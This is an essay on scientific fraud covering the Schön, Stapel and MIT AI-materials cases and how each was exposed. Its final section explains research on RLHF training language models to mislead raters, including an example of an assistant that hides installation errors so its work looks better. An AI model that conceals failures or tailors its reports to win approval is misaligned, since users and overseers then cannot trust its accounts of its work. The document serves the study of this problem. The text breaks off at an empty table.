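McEuen and Sohn took the evidence to the journals and to Bell Labs, which in May appointed a committee of five under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University. *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) considered accusations about 25 papers and examined 24 of the accusations in detail. It concluded that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 cases. Six others were troubling but not conclusive, and two had no clear connection to a publication.

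The committee had little evidence to examine. Schön had not kept proper laboratory records and had deleted almost all his raw data because, he said, his old computer lacked memory. He had no working devices left, because he had damaged them in measurement or in transit or thrown them away. The machine in Konstanz no longer produced the remarkable oxide layers. Nobody had witnessed any of his most important results. Christian Kloc, who grew the crystals, told Physics Today that he had watched Schön taking measurements and working long hours, but this did not mean he had seen a plastic superconduct.

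Some process evidence survived in Bell Labs' electronic drafts of many papers. The graphs in these drafts still contained the numbers Schön had plotted, so the committee could compare curves number by number instead of judging them by eye.

The committee sorted the accusations into three kinds. The first was *substitution of data*, in which Schön used the same curve, or part of it, for different materials or conditions. In the paper on polythiophene, one curve showed the plastic's resistance as it became a superconductor. Another showed its resistance with less charge at the surface, when it did not become a superconductor. Dividing the second curve by 3.96 gave the first, except at one point. Schön agreed that these data were invalid but could not explain where they had come from. The committee called this a clear case of misconduct.

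The second was *unrealistic precision*. In the draft paper about his oxide layers, the electric fields at which samples broke down formed an almost perfect bell curve. Suppose a fifth of the samples should fall in one column of a histogram. With 100 samples, the column would contain about 20, give or take 4, and the histogram would look ragged. With 5,000, it would contain about 1,000, give or take 28, and the histogram would look smooth. Schön's curve would have required about 5,000 measurements, far more than anyone makes in this kind of work. According to Physics Today, breakdown fields would also not be expected to follow a bell curve.

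The third was *results that contradict known physics*. In a paper on carbon-60, the resistance fell to zero much more abruptly than it should in such a thin conducting layer. Schön had used an equation to generate the part of the curve above the transition. He told the committee, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better."

Schön maintained that he had observed the effects and had only improved how they looked. Without raw data, devices or witnesses, the committee could not say whether any of the effects had occurred, but it could show that the published curves were false. Bell Labs dismissed him, journals retracted the papers, and he eventually lost his doctorate.

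The committee cleared Schön's co-authors of misconduct, but left open whether one of them, Bertram Batlogg, had met his professional responsibilities. Batlogg, a well-known superconductivity researcher, had recruited Schön and given many talks about the results. He said he had asked at the time for more data and experimental details, but a fabricator can answer such a request by inventing more. Natelson told Salon that if a student brought him results like these, he would be in the laboratory "turning the knobs myself".

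### Did science correct itself?

Goodstein, a Caltech physicist who studied research ethics, concluded in November 2002 that "the system worked". The fraud was exposed less than three years after Schön's first paper in *Science*, while the Piltdown fraud lasted about forty years. Before the verdict, Richard Friend, a leading Cambridge researcher on organic electronics, had said that two years was a reasonable time to suspend disbelief about a major breakthrough. He also said that attempts to reproduce results were the best defence against fraud. Kouwenhoven claimed that physicists had never widely accepted the results.

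Reich disagreed. "Science was corrected in the Schön case, but not by itself", she wrote in *Lessons from Schon*. Of the sceptics and the researchers in dozens of laboratories who had tried to reproduce the work, only a couple became whistle-blowers, and they did so because they had found duplicated data. Ball thought she had a fair point. McEuen's recollection also counts against Kouwenhoven's claim. He told Weiss he had thought the work the best he had seen in his career, and that many others had felt the same.

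The failed replications did contribute to Schön's exposure. Sohn told Salon that frustration about them was "hitting a crescendo", and that the data looked like "what you'd expect theoretically, not experimentally". Frustrated physicists were more likely to take a pair of matching graphs seriously. They would probably have stopped relying on Schön's results eventually, even without the duplicates. But they might have concluded only that he had been mistaken, or that nobody else had his skill, and more students would have lost years to the work.

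The outcome would have been worse if a fabricated claim had been true. Sarachik, a physicist who became president of the American Physical Society in 2003, notes that researchers have since achieved a number of the things Schön claimed, using other materials and methods. She repeats Reich's warning that if honest researchers confirm an invented result before anyone catches the fraud, the fabricator may get credit for the discovery.

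## Diederik Stapel, to 2011: invented experiments that confirmed a field's hypotheses

About a hundred groups worked on Schön's results, and their failures helped expose him, but hardly anyone tried to repeat the experiments of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist. Those who tried and failed could not publish their results. Stapel studied how surroundings and other people affect what we think and do. In 2011 he claimed in *Science* that untidy places encourage discrimination. By the time three young researchers at Tilburg University reported him that August, he had published invented or altered data in at least 55 papers and book chapters.

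Stapel was a professor at Groningen from 2000 and at Tilburg from 2006, where he became dean of his faculty. Miles Hewstone, a social psychologist at Oxford, called him "one of the bright thrusting young stars of Dutch social psychology" in a news story carried by Scientific American.

### From a table of predictions to a data file

Stapel usually worked with one partner at a time, often a doctoral student. Together they developed a theory, typically from a question the partner had brought, and spent weeks or months designing an experiment to test it. The partner prepared the questionnaires, the instructions and the sweets for the children who would take part. At Stapel's request, the partner often drew up a table of the results they expected for every hypothesis. Then they loaded everything into Stapel's car, and he said he would take it to a school.

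No experiment took place, as Tilburg's investigators explain in *Interim-rapportage inzake door prof. dr. D.A. Stapel gemaakte inbreuk op wetenschappelijke integriteit* (Levelt, Groenhuijsen and Hagenaars, 2011). Stapel claimed that he had excellent contacts at many schools, where assistants ran the sessions and entered the answers. A few weeks later he gave his research partner a complete data file, or completed tables of averages and significance tests, and the partner could start writing. Stapel often knew exactly which results to invent because the partner had supplied him with a table.

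He protected the story with realistic details. He scheduled the imaginary sessions around exams and school holidays. He would not name the schools, but he described them in enough detail for a curious student to find matching facts online. He said nobody else could contact the schools, because they would be swamped with requests and he would lose his access. He told students who asked to watch an experiment that their time was better spent on analysis and writing. If they asked for the completed questionnaires, he said that neither he nor the schools had room to keep them.

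Stapel sometimes offered a colleague an old data set that perfectly suited the colleague's current project. At Groningen he more often altered real data. Student assistants entered the answers and sent him the file, and he changed it before passing it on. After a journal commented on one paper, he took the data back for further analysis and added about ten observations, after which all the hypotheses held. The Groningen investigators had the impression that when reviewers or editors asked for more data, he generally supplied it quickly and in the form they wanted. Schön had answered his referees in the same way.

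Stapel attributed his fraud partly to ambition and partly to frustration with messy data that seldom gave clear answers, according to Retraction Watch's *An illuminating profile of Diederik Stapel in the New York Times Magazine* (2013). He told the magazine that he read the research literature closely so that he could argue his result "was the only logical thing you would find". He later described his early work in Amsterdam as "grey", because he had left out conditions and variables that did not suit him, and said it turned "black" at Groningen. He denied inventing data in Amsterdam.

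### "Too good to be true"

Most hypotheses in social psychology fail when tested, and the effects that researchers do find often vanish when someone repeats the experiment. Stapel's hypotheses nearly always held, and his effects were unusually large. Colleagues concluded that he was exceptionally good at designing experiments. According to the interim report, they said his results were "too good to be true" and meant it as a compliment.

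This belief also protected him when replications failed, because anyone who could not obtain his effects assumed they lacked his skill. One student who repeated some experiments and found no effects got no help from him. Nobody seems to have asked how he managed the practical side of his experiments. Some required buckets of water at constant temperatures, or one or two trained observers for each child, which would be very hard to arrange in a classroom.

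Some of his doctoral students collected their own data, but the results were much less interesting than those he gave them, which he had made up to be attractive. The students' own results did not lead to publications.

### The three who reported him

Others had become suspicious before 2011. In spring 2010 a graduate student noticed anomalies in three experiments that Stapel had supposedly run for him. He asked for the raw data, but Stapel said he no longer had them. Scientific American's *Reluctance to act on suspicions about fellow scientists*, quoting the New York Times Magazine, reports that the student confided in a young professor but feared for his career.

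In all, three young researchers raised doubts with senior people in the faculty before the successful report, and two professors had remarked that some data looked too good to be true. None of this led to an investigation. Complaints were supposed to go to a confidential adviser, who under national rules could not be a member of the university's board. At Tilburg, however, the adviser was the rector, the head of the university, and the board strongly supported Stapel. A student without firm proof was unlikely to go to the rector, and might instead approach a professor who was on good terms with Stapel.

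The three researchers who finally exposed him had worked with him too. In an anonymous interview summarised in Univers' *Informers in the Stapel case speak out*, they said his perfect correlations had not worried them at first. They became more suspicious when they saw that data from a supposed high-school experiment included 19-year-old pupils. They watched him and collected details for months before telling anyone in authority.

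The young researchers Stapel supervised had a lot to lose by questioning him, because he could affect their chances of a post. He had also befriended many of his students, inviting them to dinner and going to the theatre with them. Students who questioned him too persistently risked losing the collaboration or having him doubt that they were fit for a doctorate. When one young researcher at Groningen kept insisting on seeing raw data, Stapel suggested that the researcher was questioning the competence of a renowned professor, and the two had a serious row.

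In late August 2011 the three took their evidence to Marcel Zeelenberg, the department head, who went to the rector, Philip Eijlander, on Saturday 27 August. In Univers' *Rector Eijlander about the Stapel affair*, Eijlander recalls speaking to two of the three and then questioning Stapel repeatedly over the following week about how he had done his research. Stapel confessed, and the university suspended and then dismissed him.

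The interim report says that the six young whistleblowers showed more courage and alertness than the professors. It adds that nobody in authority had earlier received evidence strong enough to require formal action. The last three whistleblowers succeeded at least partly because they waited until they had such evidence, but Stapel kept supplying data while they waited.

### Checking 137 publications

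Tilburg, Groningen and Amsterdam, the three universities where Stapel had worked, each appointed a committee. The chairs were Willem Levelt, a psycholinguist, Ed Noort, an Old Testament scholar, and Pieter Drenth, a former rector of another Amsterdam university. The committees examined everything Stapel had published, not only the suspect papers, and issued a joint report, *Falende wetenschap* (*Flawed Science*; Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees, 2012).

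The committees collected data files, questionnaires, predictions and emails from Stapel's co-authors, and statisticians reanalysed the data where they could. They compared each questionnaire with the data file and the file with the published paper. If something did not match, they asked the co-authors whether there was an innocent explanation. Usually there was, or the mismatch was due to carelessness. They counted a publication as fraudulent if at least one of its experiments was fraudulent beyond reasonable doubt. Stapel gave them lists of the papers he remembered faking, but warned that his memory might be wrong.

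| Committee | Publications examined | Experimental papers with data available | Fraud established | Strong signs of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelt (Tilburg) | 54 | 38 of 46 | 34 | – |
| Noort (Groningen) | 51 | 29 of 45 | 21 | 3 |
| Drenth (Amsterdam) | 32 | 0 of 32 | – | 7 |
| Total | 137 | 67 of 123 | 55 | 10 |

Stapel or his colleagues had destroyed the Amsterdam data, as the rules of the time allowed, so the Drenth committee could only judge how probable the published figures were. The zeros and dashes for Amsterdam therefore do not mean that he was honest there.

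Ten doctoral theses he supervised also contained fraudulent chapters. The committees found no sign that any student or co-author knew about the fraud, and none of the students lost their degrees. By December 2015, journals had retracted 58 of his publications, according to headlines collected by Stanford University.

### What gave the data away

Stapel was not good at statistics and seems to have typed in many of the numbers by hand, or copied columns from one file to another. He made sure the data supported each hypothesis but paid little attention to the rest.

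Stapel's effects were far too strong. Students at Tilburg collected 158 effects from two leading journals in his field. The average difference between two groups was 0.69 standard deviations, and 80% of the effects explained less than 35% of the variation in people's answers. Some of Stapel's explained 85% or even 95%. In an experiment with two equal groups, 85% means that the group averages are almost five standard deviations apart, whereas the average heights of men and women differ by about two. Questionnaire answers are also partly noise. If 30% of the variation in a score is noise, no experiment should explain more than the other 70%, but some of Stapel's effects exceeded such limits.

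Stapel's results also showed too little chance variation. In one paper, groups in separate experiments had the same average to four decimal places. Another reported 24 tests in which two groups should not have differed, and in all 24 the test statistic, F, was below 1. With large groups and no real difference, F is below 1 about 68% of the time, so 24 independent tests would all give that result in only about one in 10,000 such papers. Carlisle's analysis of Fujii's baseline figures used the same kind of reasoning.

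The most revealing patterns involved three variables. Suppose an experiment frightens some people, and the theory predicts that fear makes them judge others more harshly. If the experiment raises fear by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of fear makes judgements 0.6 harsher, the experiment should make judgements only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 harsher. Among people who are equally afraid, it should make no difference. Stapel invented effects between two variables at a time, so he could give the experiment large effects on both fear and judgements without making those effects consistent with each other. The experiment then still appeared to change the judgements of people who were equally afraid.

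Some of the files had no missing answers, which is almost impossible when people fill in questionnaires by hand. In others, two columns were identical once the investigators sorted the rows by score. The committees note that a forger who knew more statistics could have avoided many of these signs.

### Verification bias

The committees also found many problems that did not meet their definition of fraud. They used the term *verification bias* for research methods that in some way "repress" negative results, making facts against a hypothesis less likely to come to light than facts in its favour.

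For example, researchers repeated a failed experiment with small changes until it worked, and then published only the successful version. If an effect does not exist, one experiment has a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result by the usual standard, and ten experiments have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. Researchers also borrowed a control group from a different experiment when their own did not give the difference they wanted, dropped a condition that contradicted the hypothesis, or removed unusual participants only when the result was not significant. Some of the people interviewed defended these practices by saying "that is what I have learned in practice".

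Reviewers and editors encouraged misleading reporting. The final report of the Stapel investigation describes reviewers who asked researchers to leave out conditions in which an expected effect had not appeared. Others insisted on pilot studies after the main experiment, and the researchers then presented these as if they had done them first. Reviewers often preferred an "interesting, elegant, concise and compelling story", even at the expense of scientific care, according to the report as quoted by BioEdge.

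Reviewers who gave this advice were asking authors to remove the imperfect results that might have distinguished honest papers from Stapel's. If journals expect every condition to work, a paper that reports only successes no longer stands out.

### The dispute over hindsight

Social psychologists objected strongly to the final report. Wolfgang Stroebe, an emeritus professor at Utrecht, called it an insult to the field and demanded a correction, as van Hintum reported in *Levelt maakt ten onrechte gehakt van ons* (2012). In *The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"*, he mainly argued that the committees had shown *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think something was obvious once you know about it. The committees knew they were looking at the work of a fraudster, while the reviewers had seen one paper at a time, by a star with a spotless reputation who reported plausible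 effects. Fraud is also so rare that reviewers seldom consider it.

Stroebe had studied 40 major fraud cases with two colleagues and found that reviewers had caught hardly any of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* once printed a family tree by the cardiologist John Darsee in which a 17-year-old father had children aged 8, 7, 5 and 4. Nobody concluded from Darsee's fraud that medicine was a sloppy science, or from Schön's that physics was. Stroebe also accused the committees of contradicting themselves by saying they could not judge social psychology as a whole and then criticising "certain aspects of the discipline".

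Levelt and the other two chairs answered in *The Psychologist* in February 2013. Seventy co-authors, the reviewers of leading journals and 18 committees that examined Stapel's doctoral students had seen his publications, and almost none of these people had noticed anything wrong. The chairs said they had only recommended investigating the field's reviewing practices and had made no claim about how common bad research was. They accepted that other sciences probably had similar problems, but comparing them had not been part of their task.

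An oddity in a paper can look much more suspicious in hindsight. Suppose one paper in a thousand is fraudulent, and some oddity, such as a huge effect, appears in 80% of fraudulent papers and 5% of honest ones. A reviewer who notices it should put the chance of fraud at only about 1.6%. In a collection like Stapel's, where 40% of the publications were fraudulent, the same oddity would make the chance about 91%. The interim report acknowledges that many of the peculiarities became clear only afterwards. Reviewers also never saw the data files, so they could not have found the copied columns in them.

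Some problems, however, were visible in print even without hindsight, including identical averages, impossible test results and effects several times larger than usual. A reviewer could have asked about these without suspecting fraud. Some co-authors had even published tables in which the copying was visible. The young researchers at Tilburg became suspicious without already knowing about the fraud, though they had seen Stapel's files and knew that nobody ever watched his experiments. Their success is good evidence that people close to him could have caught him, but weaker evidence that reviewers could have.

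Most of the 70 co-authors trusted Stapel for the same reasons and left the data to him, so they did not act as 70 independent checks. Their failure to catch him is therefore less damning than their number suggests. Universities could do something more direct than ask everyone to be more sceptical. The Levelt committee recommended that doctoral students normally collect their own data and have at least two supervisors. Groningen made two supervisors standard and appointed four confidential advisers, according to the University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012).

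Stroebe's objection about the field as a whole was stronger. The papers of one fraudster and his collaborators are not a representative sample of social psychology, and apart from effect sizes the committees did not check how often the same faults appeared in other people's work. A survey of American psychologists published in 2012 provided better evidence. More than 60% admitted that they had omitted some of the outcomes they measured from a paper. That supports the committees' concern about selective reporting, but does not show whether psychologists were worse than other scientists. Tilburg also investigated three people whom the Levelt committee had reported confidentially for serious violations. It found "sloppy and careless scholarship", according to Univers' *Results of study into serious violations of academic standards*, but nothing like what Stapel had done.

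## The MIT paper on AI and materials discovery, 2024 to 2025

Stapel's colleagues never contacted the schools where he said his experiments took place. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper online using data he attributed to a company he did not name. Two leading economists praised the results. MIT disowned the paper about six months after he posted it, without saying whether he had invented the data. He has told other students that the data were real.

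### A thousand scientists and an AI tool

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) describes an experiment at a large American firm whose scientists design new materials for healthcare, optics and manufacturing. In May 2022 the firm supposedly began giving them an AI tool. A scientist entered the properties a material should have, and the tool generated recipes for compounds that might have them. According to the paper, the firm randomly assigned 221 teams, with 1,018 scientists in total, to get the tool in one of three waves about six months apart, so Toner-Rodgers could compare teams that had the tool with teams still waiting for it.

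According to the paper, scientists using the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the number of product prototypes rose by 17%. The most productive tenth of scientists reportedly raised their output by 81%, while the bottom third gained little. The paper's explanation was that many of the compounds the tool suggested did not work, and only scientists with enough expertise could tell which were worth testing. In the paper's survey, 82% of scientists said they were less satisfied with their work.

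### A surprising result that fitted the theories

The two economists who praised the paper, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, disagreed about AI. *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive* (Lahart, 2024), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel Prize, feared AI would worsen inequality and do little for productivity. Autor hoped for the opposite. The paper reported that both productivity and inequality rose, which matched half of what each man expected. Acemoglu said "It's fantastic" and Autor said "I was floored," but neither changed his mind about AI.

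So the main result did not simply confirm what either man believed. The paper's explanations, however, closely followed ideas that economists already held.

| Reported result | Idea in economics |
|---|---|
| The tool took over 57% of idea-generation tasks, and scientists spent more time judging its suggestions | Machines replace people in some tasks, and people move to tasks they are relatively better at |
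| Skill in judgement explained over 80% of the difference in who benefited | Cheap predictions make human judgement more valuable |
| Scientists stopped testing at about the same success rate with and without the tool | People search until another attempt is not worth its cost |
| The firm later dismissed 3% of its researchers, mostly those with poor judgement | Firms respond more to a new technology once they have had time to reorganise |

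Toner-Rodgers also derived three predictions from a model based on Acemoglu and Autor's own earlier work, and his data agreed with all three. Earlier studies of AI writing and coding tools had found that weaker workers gained most. He reported the reverse and had an explanation. Economists like a surprising result that existing theory can explain, so if he invented the data, he matched their idea of a good paper more than their beliefs about who gains most from AI.

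### From the first doubts to MIT's statement

Toner-Rodgers started at MIT in 2023. *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Dugan and Lahart from November 2025, reports that he told friends a former classmate worked at a materials company running a large AI experiment. He took the idea to Autor, and presented early results at an MIT lunchtime seminar on 4 June 2024, with Acemoglu in the audience. In November he posted the paper and presented it at the National Bureau of Economic Research, and a witness cited it in testimony to Congress. In late December the Wall Street Journal printed a photograph of him standing between Acemoglu and Autor. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who blogged about the paper, said the photograph was one reason the article caught his attention.

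On 5 January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, emailed Autor and Acemoglu with doubts about the paper's integrity. Elkan had led machine-learning teams at Amazon and thought the tool sounded too good for something a firm had introduced in 2022. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning. He wondered why either would keep such a success secret when, as he told the Journal, they "should be boasting about it."

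According to Futurism, Autor and Acemoglu could not settle these questions themselves, and in February they went to MIT's committee on discipline. Toner-Rodgers kept promoting the paper and presented it at an online Materials Research Society workshop on 5 March.

On 16 May MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in "the veracity of the research". MIT had told Toner-Rodgers to withdraw the paper from arXiv, the online repository where he had posted it. When he did not, MIT asked arXiv to mark it as withdrawn. MIT also wrote to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where he had submitted the paper. The statement adds that he is no longer at MIT and that student privacy laws prevent the university from disclosing the outcome of its review.

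Because the review was confidential, the paper continued to circulate for months after its two most prominent supporters had begun to doubt it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that the Congressional Research Service and the European Central Bank both referred to it, and lists their publications from 27 March and 1 April. Acemoglu and Autor said they were going public because the paper was influencing discussions and projections about AI and science.

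### Who supplied the data?

On 31 January 2025 Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, about the domain corningresearch.com. Dugan and Lahart report that, according to WIPO's decision, Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. He did not respond to the complaint, and Corning took over the domain.

Corning may not have known about the paper when it complained. WIPO's *Corning Incorporated v. Magnum Domains* and *Corning Incorporated v. lost boy* (both 2025) record complaints Corning filed within the next four days about two other domains, corning.co and coirning.com. But whoever controlled corningresearch.com could send emails that seemed to come from Corning. Nobody has published evidence of what Toner-Rodgers did with the domain.

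In May he said in a WhatsApp message to other students that he had analysed real data from a large materials company, that the company had then wanted to pull out, and that he had faked an agreement to use the data. He called this "a huge and embarrassing act of dishonesty". Corning and 3M told the Journal that they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with him. Another company could have supplied the data, but then it is hard to see why he would have wanted a domain with Corning's name in it. Dugan and Lahart write that he appears to have invented the entire study.

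They also compared earlier drafts. Between the April and September 2024 drafts, the number of teams of scientists fell from 421 to 221, and the share of ideas produced by AI fell from more than three quarters to 57%. A supervisor who had read both drafts could have asked why the figures changed, though a researcher may have good reasons to drop teams or reclassify tasks. Autor would not tell the Journal whether he had seen the April draft, but said that "these are legitimate questions".

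### What a materials scientist noticed

Ben Shindel, a materials scientist, published a detailed critique, *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, in The BS Detector on the day of MIT's statement. He calls the work "entirely fraudulent" and says the data were probably fabricated from the start, though he allows that a real laboratory might have supplied some of them.

The firm itself seemed implausible to Shindel. Its scientists were spread fairly evenly across biomaterials, ceramics and glasses, metals, and polymers. He could think of only four American companies that might fit (3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning), and none fitted well, especially with a third of the scientists working on metals. Even in companies of that size, few researchers look for new materials. He also doubted that a company would run a randomised trial on a thousand of its employees and hand the data to a first-year student.

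The paper gave every new material, whether an alloy or a plastic, a quality score. The score depended on how close the material's properties, such as how strongly it bends light, came to the values its designers wanted. Shindel objected that a material's usefulness depends more on qualities such as durability, cost and ease of manufacture, which are hard to reduce to single numbers and which few laboratories would record systematically.

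The formula for the score also has a fault that a reader could find without knowing any materials science. When designers want a property to be as high or as low as possible, Toner-Rodgers sets the target at plus or minus infinity. Every material is then infinitely far from the target. Since the score is one divided by the average distance, every material with such a property scores zero, however good it is. So he did not calculate the scores as he described.

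Another measure compared the atomic structure of new crystals with that of more than 150,000 known ones. Shindel thought the comparison would be very hard for a materials scientist, and even harder for an economics student working alone. He also thought the graph of the results looked "eerily similar" to one in a study of new drugs that the paper cites. He wrote that the pattern might make sense for drugs but not for a wide range of materials.

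Finally, the results were too clear. A trial on such a complicated subject should produce some ambiguous findings, but in the paper the tool improved nearly everything Toner-Rodgers measured. The paper has three main outcomes, six measures of quality and five of novelty, and it marks all 14 effects as statistically significant. Suppose every effect was real and the study had an 80% chance of detecting each one, a common target in planning trials. If the measures were independent, it would detect all 14 only about 4% of the time. The measures overlap, so the true chance would be higher, and this alone would not prove much.

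Some of that clarity came from incorrect significance labels. One table reports the tool's effect on discoveries as 0.195, with a standard error of 0.105, and marks it as significant at the 1% level. That level requires an estimate about 2.6 times its standard error. Here the ratio is about 1.9, which is significant only at the 10% level.

### Details that economists could have checked

Other numbers in the paper contradict each other. It reports that the 1,018 scientists had been at the firm for an average of 7.1 years. A later table splits the same people into those who answered the survey, who averaged 8.3 years, and those who did not, who averaged 10.6. The average for everyone cannot be lower than both. Their time at the firm should have grown a little by the survey, which came late in the study, but according to the same two tables, their average age fell by about a year.

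The table that checks whether the randomisation worked has a similar problem. It reports the largest difference between any two waves, divided by the standard deviation. Metals specialists made up 34% of the first two waves and 20% of the third. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no characteristic at those percentages is about 0.44, so the figure should be about 0.3 (0.14/0.44), but the table gives 0.04. Every figure in that column is between 0.03 and 0.06, the small differences a reader would hope to see.

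Two tables in the appendix show estimates of the three main effects from different methods. The estimates differ, but the standard errors are identical, at 0.092, 0.022 and 0.010. Stapel's files and Schön's graphs had also repeated numbers that should have varied.

None of this proves that Toner-Rodgers invented the data, because honest authors also mislabel tables and paste in old numbers. But an economist could have found these contradictions in the December version and asked for an explanation. Like the baseline figures in Fujii's trials, they were side details that few readers had reason to examine.

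Even people with the right expertise did not look closely. Shindel saw the early press coverage but did not open the paper, because it sounded "reasonable and expected" that AI would make researchers more productive. An economist who commented on Shindel's post had skimmed the paper and noticed that the company had too many researchers and that the work seemed too much for one author. The economist recalled feeling envious of what MIT students could do.

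### Why it took months instead of years

Elkan raised his doubts less than two months after Toner-Rodgers posted the paper, and MIT disowned it about four months later. Schön's fraud lasted more than two years, and Fujii kept publishing for over a decade after colleagues first questioned his data in print.

One reason is that the paper was written for economists but made claims about a subject other people knew better. Economists could judge whether the explanations made sense, but few would have known how many companies employ a thousand people to discover materials. The press coverage brought the paper to people who did. Shindel thinks the paper would have passed peer review without this attention, and he recalls reading on Toner-Rodgers's website that the journal had already invited him to revise and resubmit it. A less famous paper with the same faults might never have reached someone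 like Elkan.

Elkan asked whether such a firm and such a tool could have existed. He could ask this without repeating the study, which nobody outside the firm could have done. Similarly, Rupp's colleagues at AEG knew that his laboratory had no room for the accelerator he described.

The people who doubted the MIT paper were also in a better position to act than those who suspected Stapel. Stapel was a dean, and the young researchers who suspected him depended on his goodwill. Elkan was an established scientist at another university, and he doubted a student whom MIT could question and discipline. Autor and Acemoglu had praised the paper but were not its co-authors, and they reported their concerns within about a month. One case is not enough to tell which of these differences mattered most.

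MIT's economists have since discussed checking students' raw data, according to Dugan and Lahart. That would make fabrication more work, but a student could invent the raw data too. To find out whether a company supplied the data, someone other than the student has to ask the company, using contact details that did not come from the student.

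## AI models trained on human approval

Rupp, Schön and Stapel learned what the people judging their work wanted to see, and supplied it. Training on human approval can make a language model's errors more convincing without anyone intending it. The theory behind this is fairly solid, but the experiments are harder to interpret, and the best-known one has flaws that its reviewers missed.

### How ratings select convincing errors

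RLHF trains a language model to give answers that a reward model predicts people will prefer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things: whether an answer is correct, whether people with limited time judge it correct, and how the reward model predicts they will judge it. Developers want correct answers and can collect people's judgements, but most of the training uses only the reward model's predictions. Higher scores therefore indicate more correct answers only to the extent that the three agree.

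*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from a standard formula for the ideal result of training on human approval. Under this formula, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and β is how hard the developers push for high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose a correct answer and a convincing wrong answer each score 2, and an obviously wrong answer scores 0. If β is 1, training multiplies the probabilities of the correct answer and the convincing wrong one by about 7.4 before rescaling.

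| Kind of answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 62% |
| Wrong but convincing | 10% | 21% |
| Obviously wrong | 60% | 17% |

After training, the share of the model's answers that were wrong fell from 70% to 38%, but the share of wrong answers that were convincing rose from 14% to 55%. A user who accepts whatever looks right would now accept more than half of the model's errors.

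When the model cannot answer a question correctly, the training can only make its errors more convincing. With the same scores, convincing errors would rise from 10% to 45% of its answers.

### When raters see only part of what happened

Even careful, competent raters may be unable to see everything a model did. This is common when a model uses software tools or runs experiments for a research paper, because much of the work happens in the background. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically.

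In their account, each sequence of events *s* has a true value *G*(*s*) to the rater, who sees only an observation of it, such as a log file. The rater's estimate, *G*ₒᵦₛ(*s*), is the average value of all the sequences that could have produced that observation, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Given enough comparisons, ordinary RLHF learns *G*ₒᵦₛ, and training pushes the model towards behaviour that looks best on average.

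The rater overestimates the work when *G*ₒᵦₛ is higher than *G* and underestimates it when *G*ₒᵦₛ is lower. Lang and colleagues define two failures, neither of which requires intent from the model. Both definitions compare the trained model with one whose behaviour is truly the best. In *deceptive inflation*, the rater overestimates the trained model's work by more on average than the best model's, and the trained model's behaviour looks better to the rater. In *overjustification*, the rater underestimates the trained model's work by less, but its behaviour is actually worse because it gives up something of value to make a good impression.

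Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, skipping the installation 0, a failure with a visible error −3, and a hidden failure −4, because the user does not know that anything is wrong. An attempt succeeds half the time. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant skipped it or hid a failure, and so values such a log at −2.

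| Behaviour | True average value | Rater's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −2.0 |

Training would favour hiding errors, which is called deceptive inflation, although showing them is better for the user. A more suspicious rater would prevent this, because a rater who was more than 75% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure would rate it below an error message.

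But suspicion can cause overjustification. Suppose a second package always installs successfully, and by default the log records only errors. A quiet installation is worth 6 to the user. A long log showing that the installation worked reduces the value to 5, because the user does not want to read it. A rater who thinks there is an even chance that the assistant skipped the package will value the empty log at only 3, so training favours the long log. In simulations of a similar case where installation could fail, Lang and colleagues found that when the rater trusted an empty log too much, the model learned to skip the installation, since an attempt could produce a visible error.

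"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if the behaviour that looks best to a human rater is not truly the best, the rater must, on average, overestimate it more or underestimate it less than the truly best behaviour. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. The gap between the rater's average estimate and the true average equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. Moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one raises the estimate and lowers the true value. This widens the gap, so overestimation must rise, underestimation must fall, or both.

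Developers do not know what real raters believe. If they knew exactly, they could sometimes infer the true values from the ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases and got the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck. In the fourth, a successful installation left the same log whether or not the assistant had been ready to hide errors, so developers could not learn from any number of ratings how the user valued the difference.

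### Judges with three minutes

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes errors more convincing to real people. In one task, a model answered reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY dataset, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The 35 judges, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

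For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model based on human judgements of similar arguments. They trained another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Judges in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

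The main measure was the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted. The researchers calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rate could not rise just because the model now failed on different questions.

| Task and reward | False approvals before RLHF | False approvals after RLHF | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
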